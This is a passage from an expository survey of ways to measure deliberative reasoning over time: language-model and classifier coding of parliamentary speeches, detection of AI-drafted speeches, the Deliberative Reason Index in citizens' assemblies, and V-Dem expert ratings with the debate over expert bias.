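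A newer version of the score relies less on particular words. Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026), in *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy*, had three small language models rate passages from 0 to 4 for evidence-based and evidence-free language, and averaged the result with an embedding score. On the same 592 excerpts, the new score ordered pairs correctly 82.5% of the time. They applied it to seven countries' parliaments between 1946 and 2025. In the United States, they describe a rise until the late twentieth century, then more volatility and a recent decline. This supports a recent decline, but the trend seems less regular than the near-straight line in the earlier study, so the decline's timing and steadiness may depend partly on the method.

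*Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026), by the same researchers, compares individual members. Its published instructions to the models list moral appeals as a sign of evidence-free language, so a carefully reasoned speech against torture could score low. Members who used more evidence-based language in speeches also tended to use more of it on Twitter (a correlation of 0.44), which suggests that the score reflects a personal habit. But the score also depends on a member's position. Committee chairs scored higher than otherwise similar members, and members of the minority party scored lower, so a change in who speaks could also change the average score.

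### Classifiers trained on hand-coded text

A classifier learns which patterns in a text predict the codes that people have given it, then uses those patterns to code new text. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) describes DelibAnalysis, which adapts the Discourse Quality Index to this method. DelibAnalysis uses random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees.

AQuA, from 2024, predicts 20 separate features of an online comment, such as whether it gives reasons, shows respect or tells a personal story. *Supporting Online Discussions* (2024) gives the formula for the total, which AQuA then rescales to run from 0 to 5:

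score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀f₂₀

Each f is the predicted strength of one feature, and each w is its weight. AQuA was trained to predict the features using comments that experts had coded, while the weights come from non-experts' judgments of how good comments are. Its developers checked its scores against those that people gave.

AQuA's combined score is useful for highlighting good comments on a discussion site, but less so for tracking trends, because a combined score can hide opposite changes in its parts. AQuA was also trained on German online comments, and a classifier trained on one kind of text often does worse on another. A series covering several decades would need hand-coded examples from every period, so using a classifier would save less work.

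### Language models with a codebook

A language model can code text from written instructions, as a new human coder would. Bosley gave several models the theory behind the Discourse Quality Index, its coding rules and a few coded examples, along with each speech to be coded and the start of up to four speeches before it. He compared the models' codes with those of experts for speeches from two US Congresses.

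In the 2024 preprint, GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, was off by an average of 0.67 points per category when given no examples. A cheaper model given 25 examples had the lowest average error, about 0.43. All the models did best on participation, where almost every speech gets the same code. They did much worse on respect for counterarguments, where the cheaper model was still off by about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 4. In the published version, Bosley (2025), newer models from OpenAI and Google agreed with the experts about as well as human coders do, and adding more examples stopped helping after about 25 to 50.

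The preprint's standard for success was lenient. Bosley treated an average error of 1 point as the level of a good human coder. But when 90% of speeches are neutral towards the groups they mention, a program that always answers "neutral" has an average error of only about 0.1 points.

Liu's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (2026), shows how much the choice of standard matters. Two trained people and four language models coded 200 short contributions to House of Commons debates on public safety. Each model coded every contribution five times, and Liu took the median for each model and then the median of the four. The table gives agreement as AC1, with weighted kappa in brackets. Both correct for chance agreement, but AC1 stays high when most contributions get the same code.

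| Category | The two people | Models and lead coder | Models and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 (0.12) | 0.74 (0.10) | 0.87 (0.57) |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 (0.25) | 0.89 (0.23) | 0.93 (0.40) |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.10) | 0.76 (0.17) |

Liu had planned to use kappa as the main statistic but switched to AC1 because the codes were so unevenly distributed. By AC1, the models agreed with the lead coder about as well as the second human coder did. Liu concludes that the models could code justification and respect for groups without a human coder, but counterarguments only alongside one.

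However, matching two human coders is a low bar when they disagree with each other. The lead coder found a substantive answer to an opposing view in 47.5% of the contributions, and the second coder in 1%. The lead coder gave credit for reframing an opponent's position, while the second required an explicit rebuttal. The models' codes mostly matched the second coder's. Liu blames the codebook's wording rather than the models, which seems right, but it means we don't yet know how often these politicians answered each other. Even for justification, the two coders' kappa was 0.12, far below the 0.615 that the index's creators reported for their own coding of a Commons debate.

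The models' main advantage for measuring trends is their low price. Bosley estimates that expert coding costs about $10 per speech, and GPT-4o with 25 examples roughly 10 cents. At those prices, coding the 9,800 speeches per period needed to detect the fall in the running example would cost about $1,000 instead of $98,000. A stored copy of an open model can also apply the same standard to every decade, whereas the members of human coding teams change.

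But coding more speeches doesn't remove the model's errors. Suppose a model catches 70% of disrespectful speeches and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A true fall of 5 percentage points in disrespect is then measured as 5 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 3 points. If false alarms also rise from 10% to 14% because the model misclassifies newer slang, the measured decline disappears. Researchers therefore need a fresh hand-coded sample from each period, even if the model codes everything else.

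### Speeches drafted with AI

In September 2026 The Economist published estimates of how much parliamentary speech AI had drafted. The estimate for Britain was about one word in ten, according to Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian reprint. In Canada's House of Commons, the detection program Pangram flagged as much as 20%, Ritchie and Baxter (2026) report in *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons*. Some Canadian MPs deny using AI to write what they say. In *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, Smith (2026) reports an estimate for Australia similar to Canada's, but doubts that detectors are reliable on MPs' formulaic speeches.

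*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (Allen, 2026), a small study of the Welsh parliament, addresses part of that doubt. It ran Pangram on 300 extracts from before ChatGPT's release and 300 later ones, matched for length and type of business. Pangram flagged none of the earlier extracts, so its false alarm rate on such speeches is probably no more than about 1%. It flagged 1% of the later extracts from 2024–25, 15% of those from early 2026 and 27% of those from after the 2026 election. False alarms can hardly explain that rise, unless the speeches politicians write themselves have become more like chatbot text.

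Written documents show the same trend. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on British ministerial statements and Swedish motions from before ChatGPT, and on AI-written versions of them. When they applied it to newer documents, they found a steady rise in undisclosed AI use in both parliaments from 2022 onwards.

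Smith points out that Canadian MPs have long read out talking points from their leaders' offices and speeches written by civil servants. But people still had to think of the arguments, so the record at least reflected the abilities of politicians and their staff. Letters to representatives and comments on proposed rules probably lose more of their value as evidence, because citizens rarely had staff to write for them.

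Even modest use of AI could hide a decline. Suppose AI-drafted speeches score half a standard deviation higher for justification than the same politicians' own speeches would. Once AI drafts 8% of speeches, the average rises by 0.04 standard deviations, enough to cancel the fall in the running example. At 27%, the rise would cancel a fall more than three times as large. Removing the flagged speeches wouldn't solve this, because the politicians who still write their own may be the ones who were best at justification.

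Using a language model as the coder could make the problem worse, because it may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. *ParliaBench* (2025), which tests how well models write British parliamentary speeches, warns that models used as judges may be biased. If they do score such text higher, scores would rise as AI drafting spread, even if the arguments were no better.

Suvanto and colleagues have already produced texts that could help test this. They had a model summarize 1,400 human-written texts in each language, then had models write new texts from the summaries. Researchers could ask a language model and trained people to code both versions, without telling either which was which. If the model rated the AI versions above the human ones by a wider margin than the people did, the difference would estimate the model's bias. Polished prose may sway people too, so they would need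 to judge the reasons and not the style.

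## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies as repeated tests

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are both mini-publics, in which citizens, usually chosen by lot, learn about a public question and discuss it over several days. Participants have to answer each other face to face and on the spot, whereas a politician can read out a speech that a chatbot drafted. Researchers have measured how participants reason before and after such events, and most groups improve. But organizers hold them to advise governments or to study deliberation, and no set of events so far shows whether a whole population is getting better or worse at deliberating.

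### How the events work

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab developed the deliberative poll and has run more than 150 of them, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). One of the best known is America in One Room, from September 2019. According to Participedia, the organizers surveyed a stratified random sample of registered American voters about immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Some 523 people then met for a long weekend. They read a briefing on specific proposals, discussed them in small moderated groups, questioned experts with opposing views, and then took the survey again. NORC's *America in One Room* explains that a control group took both surveys without attending, so researchers could separate the effect of the weekend from that of the month's news.

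Participants in a deliberative poll answer privately and don't have to agree, whereas a citizens' assembly usually ends with joint recommendations. Veri (2024) studied three small assemblies on climate policy in the Swiss canton of Zurich in *Fostering Reasoning in the Politically Disengaged*. In each, 20 or 21 residents chosen by stratified lottery met for four days. They learned about the topic and the rules of discussion, heard from experts and interest groups, discussed the options with trained facilitators, and wrote a report that the town authorities could accept or ignore.

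Having to agree can change how people reason. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) describes how members of British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform came under pressure to join a consensus so that they would have more influence on the coming referendum. A difference in scores between a poll and an assembly could therefore come from their different formats.

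### Everyday and latent capacity

A survey at the start of an event shows how people reason about an issue in everyday life, using what they have picked up from the news and friends, and a survey at the end shows how they reason after good information, time and a fair discussion. Niemeyer and colleagues describe the ability to reason well about politics as often latent, meaning people have it but seldom use it until conditions are right. They accept that people often reason poorly about politics, but attribute this more to the conditions than to the people.

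Delegating judgments to AI could affect either kind of capacity. Suppose that two events, 15 years apart, used the same test of reasoning, and that a higher score is better (the numbers are invented):

| | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Second event, if people are out of practice | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Second event, if people have lost the skill | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

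In both versions of the second event, people's everyday reasoning has declined by the same amount. A few days of discussion bring them back to the earlier level if they are only out of practice, but not if they have lost the skill. An ordinary survey couldn't distinguish these two cases, because it measures only the starting score. The gain during the event is misleading by itself, because it is largest when people are out of practice.

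### The Deliberative Reason Index

Most deliberative polls measure changes of opinion, but people can change their minds for bad reasons. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) instead measures how well people's choices fit their reasons, compared across a group. It scores the views people hold before and after talking, whereas the coding of speeches at EuroPolis scored how participants talked.

Participants rate 20 to 40 statements, called considerations, about the issue and rank a smaller set of policy options. Niemeyer and colleagues give the example of a citizens' jury on a rough track through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. One consideration was that nobody should develop World Heritage areas, and the options included paving the track and closing it.

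For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similarly the two rated the considerations and how similarly they ranked the options. Both figures are Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two people put everything in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The gap between the two correlations is the pair's mismatch. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

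DRI = 1 − (2/nₚ) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Here ρ is the correlation, C is a person's ratings of the considerations, P is their ranking of the options, and nₚ is the number of pairs of people. The score is 1 minus twice the average mismatch. It is 1 if every pair agrees exactly as much about the options as about the considerations, and close to 0 if people answer at random. Flechtner gives the range as −1 to 1, but the formula allows lower scores. Two people who agreed on every consideration and ranked the options in opposite orders would score −3.

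Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are discussing rents. The options are to cap rents, build public housing, subsidize poorer tenants or do nothing, and Anna ranks them in that order. Carla puts subsidies first, then doing nothing, a cap and public housing. Ben sees the issue much as Anna does, but his ranking is closer to Carla's. He puts subsidies first, then a cap, doing nothing and public housing.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Mismatch |
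|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Anna and Carla | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The average mismatch is 0.533, so the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.533 = −0.07. During the discussion, Ben decides that a cap fits his reasons better and moves it above subsidies. His agreement with each of the others on the options is now 0.4. The mismatches become 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so the DRI rises to 0.47.

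Anna and Carla disagree about nearly everything, but they have no mismatch at any point because they disagree about what to do exactly as much as they disagree about the issue. Agreement alone doesn't raise the score. The index can also be very sensitive in a small group, since Ben raised the score by more than half a point by swapping two options.

### Nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the DRI for 19 forums, all in Western countries. Seventeen consisted of ordinary citizens and two of stakeholders. The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and 11 of those rises were statistically significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. The average gain, estimated with a model of all the forums together, was 0.11.

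The largest gain was in the Queensland jury, where the score for 12 people rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the low starting score to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had divided people who agreed on much of the substance. So a starting score depends on how campaigners have argued about the topic as well as how well people can reason about it.

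Only three of the forums had a control group, and two of them shared the same one. In Uppsala, Sweden, the scores of two groups that discussed policy on begging rose by 0.19 and 0.24, while the score of their control group, 20 people who only took the survey twice, fell from 0.40 to 0.28. In an Australian jury on genome editing, the score rose by 0.13, compared with 0.02 in its control group. These comparisons support the view that deliberation raises the DRI. But the Uppsala control group shows that a small group's score can move by 0.12 without deliberation, which is as much as the average gain.

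How a group prepares for the discussion seems to matter a good deal. Niemeyer and colleagues sorted the forums into five levels of "group building", from almost none to a session where participants worked out their own rules for the discussion. The averages below are calculated from their published scores, counting each forum equally.

| Group building at the start | Forums | Average change in DRI |
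|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | −0.13 |
| Formal introductions | 3 | +0.04 |
| Briefing on how to deliberate | 4 | +0.13 |
| Participants set their own rules | 10 | +0.20 |
| Own rules plus mindfulness training | 1 | +0.24 |

Leaving out the Queensland jury reduces the 0.20 to 0.16, so the pattern doesn't depend on it. But the forums also differed in topic, country and organizer. The two Uppsala groups are a cleaner comparison because they had the same topic and survey. One had only a briefing and the other had the full group building with mindfulness training, and their gains differed by just 0.05. Group building probably helps, especially on complex issues, where Niemeyer and colleagues found it most useful, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Longer forums didn't have larger gains.

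*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, a 2025 follow-up, adds three Swiss cases, for a total of 22 forums and 427 people. The average gain was 0.89 standard deviations, which is very large, but gains varied far more than chance would explain. Fourteen forums improved significantly and one got significantly worse. If forums keep varying this much, roughly one new forum in eight would lower the score. According to the paper, groups may be held back because participants who expect a final vote may concentrate on winning it, and because stakeholders may stick to the considerations that affect them.

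Veri's Zurich assemblies offer the best evidence that some people's capacity is latent. He compared participants who always or often voted with those who voted less. Before the assemblies, the frequent voters scored 0.22 and the others 0.03. Afterwards, the scores were 0.32 and 0.37, which was not a significant difference. This would be expected if the less frequent voters had lacked practice or information more than ability. However, only 45 of the 62 participants gave usable answers, and there was no control group. A group with an unusually low first score also tends to score higher the second time by chance alone.

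### Consistency and good judgment

A group can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. If everyone in the rent discussion came to believe, falsely, that rent caps had never reduced building anywhere, and ranked a cap first for that reason, their DRI could rise. The formula doesn't check whether a consideration is true. This is deliberate. *Deliberative reason index* (2022), a chapter on the method, presents it as a way to evaluate outcomes "without imposing external standards on their content".

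The formula can also give good reasoning a lower score. Ben agreed with Anna about most considerations, but if he thought a cap would halve the number of new homes, that alone could justify his preference for subsidies. The index counts his original ranking as a mismatch because it compares whole sets of ratings and doesn't account for which consideration he found decisive.

Niemeyer and colleagues have a better answer to the worry that people give in to the group. If participants' rankings of what to do converged while their views of the issue stayed apart, the DRI would fall. Conforming on both would raise it, but people answered the surveys in private, and pairs who still disagreed about both also became more consistent. *Deliberative Distortions?* looked for group pressure in 21 deliberative polls, across 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. It found no routine tendency for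 groups to become uniform, move to extremes or adopt the views of their most advantaged members.

Scores can also rise because some participants leave. In one forum on climate change, the strongest sceptics walked out once they realized that their views wouldn't prevail, and the DRI then improved. A researcher who saw only the final score would credit the discussion with an improvement that came partly from the sceptics' departure.

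A discussion can score well on comment quality without doing much to improve how well a group's reasons and choices fit together, which is what the DRI measures. Flechtner had groups of five AI agents discuss 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. On AQuA, the automated measure of comment quality, they scored 2.94, almost the same as the human participants at EuroPolis (2.98). But their DRI rose by only about 0.03, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The DRI is therefore a useful addition to measures of comment quality, but researchers who want to measure judgment also need to test whether participants can recognize false claims and answer objections.

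### What participants learn and keep

Participants in these events usually learn facts about the topic after days of reading and questioning experts. These gains show that people can learn about politics when someone gives them the time and material, but they are weak evidence about civic capacity because they depend on how closely the test follows the briefing. A larger gain at a later event could just mean that the briefing was clearer.

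The changes that last may not be the ones organizers wanted. Right after America in One Room, Democrats felt 13 points warmer towards Republicans, and Republicans felt 14 points warmer towards Democrats, according to NORC. Participants had also moderated many of their policy views. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, they eventually returned to their old views but remained more engaged in civic life. After a later event in the same series, on democratic reform, some of the change in opinion lasted. Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30% to 48%, then fell to 38% three months later.

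In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) compared the 2019 participants with the control group about a year after the event. The two groups differed significantly in both how they intended to vote and how they voted. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that the effect on turnout was large and that the people most likely to show these effects had come to follow politics more.

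If that is right, a knowledge test a year later would measure both what people remembered from the weekend and what they had learned since because they were paying more attention. Participants would also no longer be typical citizens after a weekend of deliberating, so researchers would need a new sample for every round.

### Why separate events don't form a trend

The large American polls differ in topic, format and participants. DeliberationBench lists polls on national policy in 2019, climate and energy in 2021 (962 people), democratic reform in 2022 (582) and AI chatbots in 2023 (393). The 2019 poll was in person and the 2021 poll was online. In 2024 the lab held a poll of more than 400 young voters, and Siu followed it with two later surveys, reported in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*. If participants reasoned worse in 2024 than in 2019, the cause could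 be their age, the topics, the election-year political climate or a loss of skill.

Comparing DRI scores is no easier. Niemeyer and colleagues note that scores are strictly comparable only if the groups took the same survey, and each topic needs its own survey. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* explains that researchers usually build these surveys from long interviews and media analysis, and that the lack of a standard procedure makes results harder to compare. It proposes having a language model draft the statements from news articles. This would save labour, but it would add another source of change if the model were updated between rounds.

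The 19 forums give an idea of how much the choice of event matters. Their starting scores have a standard deviation of 0.14. If researchers compared these forums with another 19 on different topics some years later, the minimum detectable change in the average starting score would be

2.8 × 0.14 × √(2/19) ≈ 0.13

That is more than the average gain from a whole deliberation. The minimum detectable change in the gain itself is about 0.14, which equals the simple average of the 19 gains. Researchers could therefore reliably detect a loss of latent capacity only if deliberation no longer produced any gain.

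Participants also differ from the wider population, because invited people can decline. In Uppsala, the low chance of influencing policy put off people who wanted direct influence. If people with less confidence in their own judgment became more likely to decline, perhaps because they were used to asking a chatbot, participants' scores could stay the same while the population's capacity fell. The control group doesn't solve this if its members also agreed to take part in the study.

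Even a standard format tends to change over time. The Citizens' Initiative Review is about as close as mini-publics have come to a repeated test. In each review, 20 to 24 citizens examine a ballot measure and write a page of findings and arguments for other voters. Oregon began holding these reviews in 2010, other states and cities copied them, and there had been 15 by 2018. But every review dealt with a different measure, and after 2012 the organizers cut the length from five days to three and a half to save money.

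### A repeatable version

A deliberative poll or citizens' assembly designed to track capacity would keep the same length, group size, method of forming groups and moderator instructions in every round. The organizers would publish these rules so that another team could follow them ten years later. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a virtual assembly that comes fairly close to this form. In spring 2023, a demographically representative sample of the UK population met online for three one-hour sessions, and every group discussed the same nine questions for about 15 minutes each. But the assembly had no experts or briefings, and an AI system drafted the groups' common statements, so the results wouldn't serve as an unaided baseline.

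Moderators are the hardest part to hold constant, since a good one can rescue a poor discussion. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and their colleagues study automated deliberation as a way to reach many more people. Reusing one saved version of such software could also keep moderation the same for every group in every round. The software would have to be limited to tasks such as dividing speaking time, because if it suggested arguments, it would be doing part of what the test is supposed to measure.

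Next, the organizers would need parallel topics, meaning different questions of similar difficulty. They could write perhaps eight and try them all in the first year, assigning participants to topics at random to measure how scores differ between topics. Each later round would repeat some topics and replace any that events had made outdated, as school tests do with trend items. Using several topics makes it less likely that an outside event, such as a nearby city capping rents, would be mistaken for a change in people.

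Two control groups would be better than one. The first would take both surveys and do nothing in between, which would show the effect of the news and of taking the survey twice. The second would also read the briefing but skip the discussion. The difference between this group and the full participants would be the effect of discussion, which a normal deliberative poll can't separate from the effect of the reading. Researchers should also give a short version of the first survey to people who decline to attend, to see whether participants are becoming less typical.

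Participants should take the first survey at the venue, under supervision and without phones, because AI help could distort the DRI in either direction. Flechtner describes a study in which human participants averaged 0.34, while language models averaged 0.18 when researchers compared their answers with the participants' answers. A few people copying from chatbots would therefore probably lower a group's score. But if everyone copied the same chatbot's answers, every pair would agree completely about both the considerations and the options, so all the mismatches would be zero and the group would get a perfect DRI of 1.

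Even if the surveys are supervised, participants in a four-day event can ask a chatbot about the topic every evening. The organizers could ask them not to, or at least record who did. Otherwise the final score would no longer measure what people can achieve through discussion alone.

An unaided first round today would still come several years after ChatGPT's release, but data from older events can partly fill the gap. *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a free software package for calculating the DRI, includes the individual answers from 24 deliberations. A team could repeat one of these events in the same place, with the same survey and a new sample. It would need to calculate both scores with the same version of the formula, because the package offers an original and an adjusted one. For the reasons above, one repeat would provide little evidence, but ten would begin to show whether starting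 scores or gains had changed.

Sample size would remain a problem. With 500 participants per round, about as many as in America in One Room, the minimum detectable change is 0.18 standard deviations, and the true figure would be larger because members of a small group influence one another. The chance of detecting the fall of 0.04 standard deviations in the running example of heavy AI use would be about one in ten. Raising that chance to 80% would take 9,800 participants per round, and paying each of them the 600 francs that Zurich participants received would cost almost 6 million francs per round.

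Large surveys would be better suited to looking for a decline, and deliberative events to finding out what kind it is. Heavy and light users of AI could take part in the same events, and researchers could check whether the heavy users start lower and whether they catch up, as the infrequent voters did in Zurich. With 250 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The cheapest way to begin would be to add one standard topic and one supervised survey to deliberative polls organizers are already planning.

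## Expert ratings of deliberation in whole countries

Even a large deliberative poll involves only a few hundred people. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate deliberation in whole countries instead. It publishes scores for 179 countries every year, and most of the series go back to 1900. Over the past decade, more countries' scores fell than rose. But most of the ratings describe how politicians behave, so they are weak evidence of whether citizens are losing the ability to deliberate.

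### The five questions

V-Dem's deliberative component index combines the answers to five questions about what happens when a country considers an important policy change. The last column of the table, calculated from the V-Dem Institute's *Structure of Aggregation*, shows how much of the variation in the answers to each question reflects a factor common to all five.

| Question | What experts judge | Variation due to the common factor |
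|---|---|---|
| Reasoned justification | Whether political elites give public reasons for their positions | 66% |
| Common good | Whether elites appeal to the good of society | 40% |
| Respect for counterarguments | Whether elites acknowledge and respect opposing arguments | 67% |
| Range of consultation | How widely leaders consult other elites | 75% |
| Engaged society | How widely and independently the public discusses the policy | 76% |

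*V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible answers to the question on reasoned justification. Suppose a government wants to cap rents. It would get a 0 if leaders only announced that rents must be capped, and a 1 if they gave a reason that was false or didn't support the policy. It would get a 2 for one simple reason, such as that tenants can't afford the increases, and a 3 for several reasons or one complex and complete one. These levels resemble the ones researchers use to code actual speeches, but here an expert gives one rating for everything a country's elites said in a year.

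Only the question on engaged society is about the public, and its lowest answer is for countries that almost never allow public deliberation. A country can therefore get a low rating because its people aren't free to discuss policy, even if they would be good at it.

### From ratings to a score

V-Dem aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country, at least three of them nationals or permanent residents. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the experts have PhDs. Each expert answers an online survey and states how confident they are in every rating.

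A simple average of the ratings could mislead, because one expert's 2 may be another's 1. V-Dem instead uses item response theory, the family of models behind the school tests. The model treats the quality of a country's deliberation as a latent trait, z, which each expert sees imperfectly. In simplified form, the chance that an expert gives a rating above option k is

P(rating above k) = Φ(β × z − τₖ)

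Here Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a probability, τₖ is the expert's threshold for going above option k, and β is the expert's reliability. Suppose two experts, both with a β of 1, rate a country with z = 0. The lenient one, whose threshold for going above 1 is −0.5, has a 69% chance of giving a 2 or higher. The strict one, whose threshold is 0.5, has a 31% chance. In this model, the experts can disagree because their thresholds differ, without either being wrong about the country.

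An expert with a low β gives ratings that hardly depend on the country. If z rises from 0 to 1, the lenient expert's chance of giving a 2 or higher rises from 69% to 93%. With a β of 0.2, it would rise only to 76%. The model estimates β from how well an expert's ratings fit those of the others, and gives less weight to experts whose ratings fit badly. It produces a best estimate with an uncertainty range, which is wider when experts disagree or few of them rated the country. A second model, a factor analysis, then combines the estimates for the five questions into an index from 0 to 1.

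Most experts rate only one country, so their thresholds could differ systematically from those of experts elsewhere. Some 600 to 700 "bridge" experts rate more than one. If a bridge expert gives Slovakia lower ratings than other experts on Slovakia do, the model can treat this person as strict and adjust their ratings of Czechia. Coppedge and colleagues say that bridge experts alone don't fully solve the problem of comparing countries, which is one reason V-Dem also uses vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, so differences between their ratings must come from the experts.

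### Scores and trends in the 2026 data

In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count a country as having changed if its index moved by at least 0.05 and the uncertainty ranges for the two years don't overlap. By this standard, deliberation worsened in 26 countries between 2015 and 2025 and improved in 11. The other 142 didn't clearly change. Between 1990 and 2000, it improved in 41 countries and worsened in nine.

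Some of these changes may be due to chance. V-Dem's usual low and high estimates mark a 68% range. If the count uses those ranges and errors in the two years were independent, about 16% of countries with no real change would still have ranges that don't overlap, producing roughly 14 apparent falls and 14 apparent rises. The number of false changes is probably much lower, because an expert who was too harsh about 2015 is likely to be too harsh about 2025. Even so, the 11 improvements are weaker evidence of real change than the 26 declines.

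On the separate questions, range of consultation fell in 37 countries, engaged society in 34 and reasoned justification in 28. The other two questions aren't among the 20 V-Dem indicators that fell in the most countries. The first three all fell in the United States, and some of the largest falls in reasoned justification were there and in Hong Kong.

The table gives the 2025 scores for some countries. The last column is V-Dem's separate index of political participation, which is based on civil society, referendums and local and regional elections.

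| Country | Deliberative score | Standard deviation | World rank | Participatory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.99 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Germany | 0.98 | 0.022 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Libya | 0.84 | 0.093 | 35 | 0.24 |
| Estonia | 0.84 | 0.082 | 36 | 0.63 |
| Czechia | 0.81 | 0.089 | 45 | 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 0.62 | 0.120 | 88 | 0.56 |
| United States | 0.61 | 0.126 | 91 | 0.64 |
| Slovakia | 0.37 | 0.123 | 134 | 0.64 |
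| Hungary | 0.30 | 0.104 | 142 | 0.54 |
| Hong Kong | 0.16 | 0.084 | 161 | 0.13 |

Some of these scores are hard to believe. Libya, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy, ranks just above Estonia, and Vietnam, another closed autocracy, is level with the United States. Libya's leaders may have to consult many factions to get anything done, but it seems at least as likely that experts on different countries still use the scale differently, despite the bridges and vignettes.

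Changes within a country should be more trustworthy, since many of the same experts rate it every year, but only large changes can be detected. The standard deviation of the American score is 0.126. If errors in two years were independent, the minimum detectable change would be 2.8 × √2 × 0.126 = 0.50, or half the scale. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, it would be about 0.22, which is roughly the gap between the United States and Estonia.

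V-Dem also recalculates the whole series every year as it adds experts and improves its methods. A difference between a score published in 2016 and one published in 2026 could therefore come from a revision rather than a change in the country, so anyone tracking a trend should take all the years from the same release.

### Have experts become more pessimistic?

Adding more experts can't correct an error they all share. In the formula above, if every expert with a β of 1 raised their thresholds by 0.3, the ratings would look exactly as if z had fallen by 0.3. The model's estimate of z would fall even though only the experts' standards had changed.

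In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng argue that something like this may explain part of the recent decline in democracy scores. They used indicators that require little judgment, such as whether the governing party lost an election. The rate at which governing parties lose has stayed fairly constant since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times and seriously tried to evade it 60 times, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail rose, while the number killed fell. An index of 12 such indicators kept rising slowly after 2000, while expert-based scores declined modestly in the past decade.

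Little and Meng suggest that years of news about democratic decline may have made experts stricter. They acknowledge that leaders may now be undermining democracy in subtler ways that don't show up in election results, which could also explain the difference. They think expert bias probably explains at least some of the difference but don't claim to have proved it.

V-Dem's own researchers, Knutsen and colleagues, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They concede that their model probably couldn't correct for experts who all became stricter together, but they find little sign that this happened. If it had, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral democracy index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and didn't clearly change in more than 100. Experts can also revise their old ratings, and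 those who had become more pessimistic might have lowered them. But fewer than 1.4% of experts changed their earlier ratings on any of the questions examined, and those who did weren't systematically more pessimistic.

These tests make a uniform shift unlikely. They are less able to rule out a shift confined to countries with a lot of alarming news coverage, which would also lower ratings in some places and not others. The revision test is weak evidence too, because experts whose standards had drifted might not notice, or might not bother to revise their old ratings.

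Knutsen and colleagues are more persuasive when they criticize the alternative, Little and Meng's index. It depends mainly on elections and formal rules, and 43% of its country-years lack at least a quarter of the indicators. Objective indicators can also become less accurate over time, as when a government learns to win by controlling the media instead of stuffing ballot boxes. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, a reply from Freedom House, which publishes its own expert-based ratings, likewise attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators each side used.

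*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that American experts who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other experts in the same surveys. This suggests that V-Dem doesn't recruit unusually pessimistic experts, but it can't rule out that the whole profession has become more pessimistic, because it compares experts only with each other.

### What the dispute means for deliberation

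Little and Meng's evidence doesn't show that the deliberative scores are wrong, because whether a president lost an election isn't a measure of whether she answered her opponents' arguments. But Knutsen and colleagues' revision test doesn't support the scores either, since it covered the questions behind the electoral and liberal democracy indices. The worry about changing standards applies at least as much to deliberation, because judging whether a justification is "complex" takes more interpretation than judging whether an opposition party boycotted an election. When Knutsen and colleagues compared two election questions, experts disagreed systematically only on the more subjective one.

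In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues try to connect the two kinds of evidence by mapping observable facts onto the subjective democracy scores. Few such facts are available for deliberation. Codes from speech transcripts come closest, but they cover few countries and have problems of their own.

Vignettes could provide a more direct check. If experts rated the same description of an invented country more harshly in 2026 than in 2018, their standards must have changed. This would work much like the trend items in school tests. V-Dem would need to keep some vignettes unchanged for many years and give them to new experts as well as returning ones, who might remember their earlier answers.

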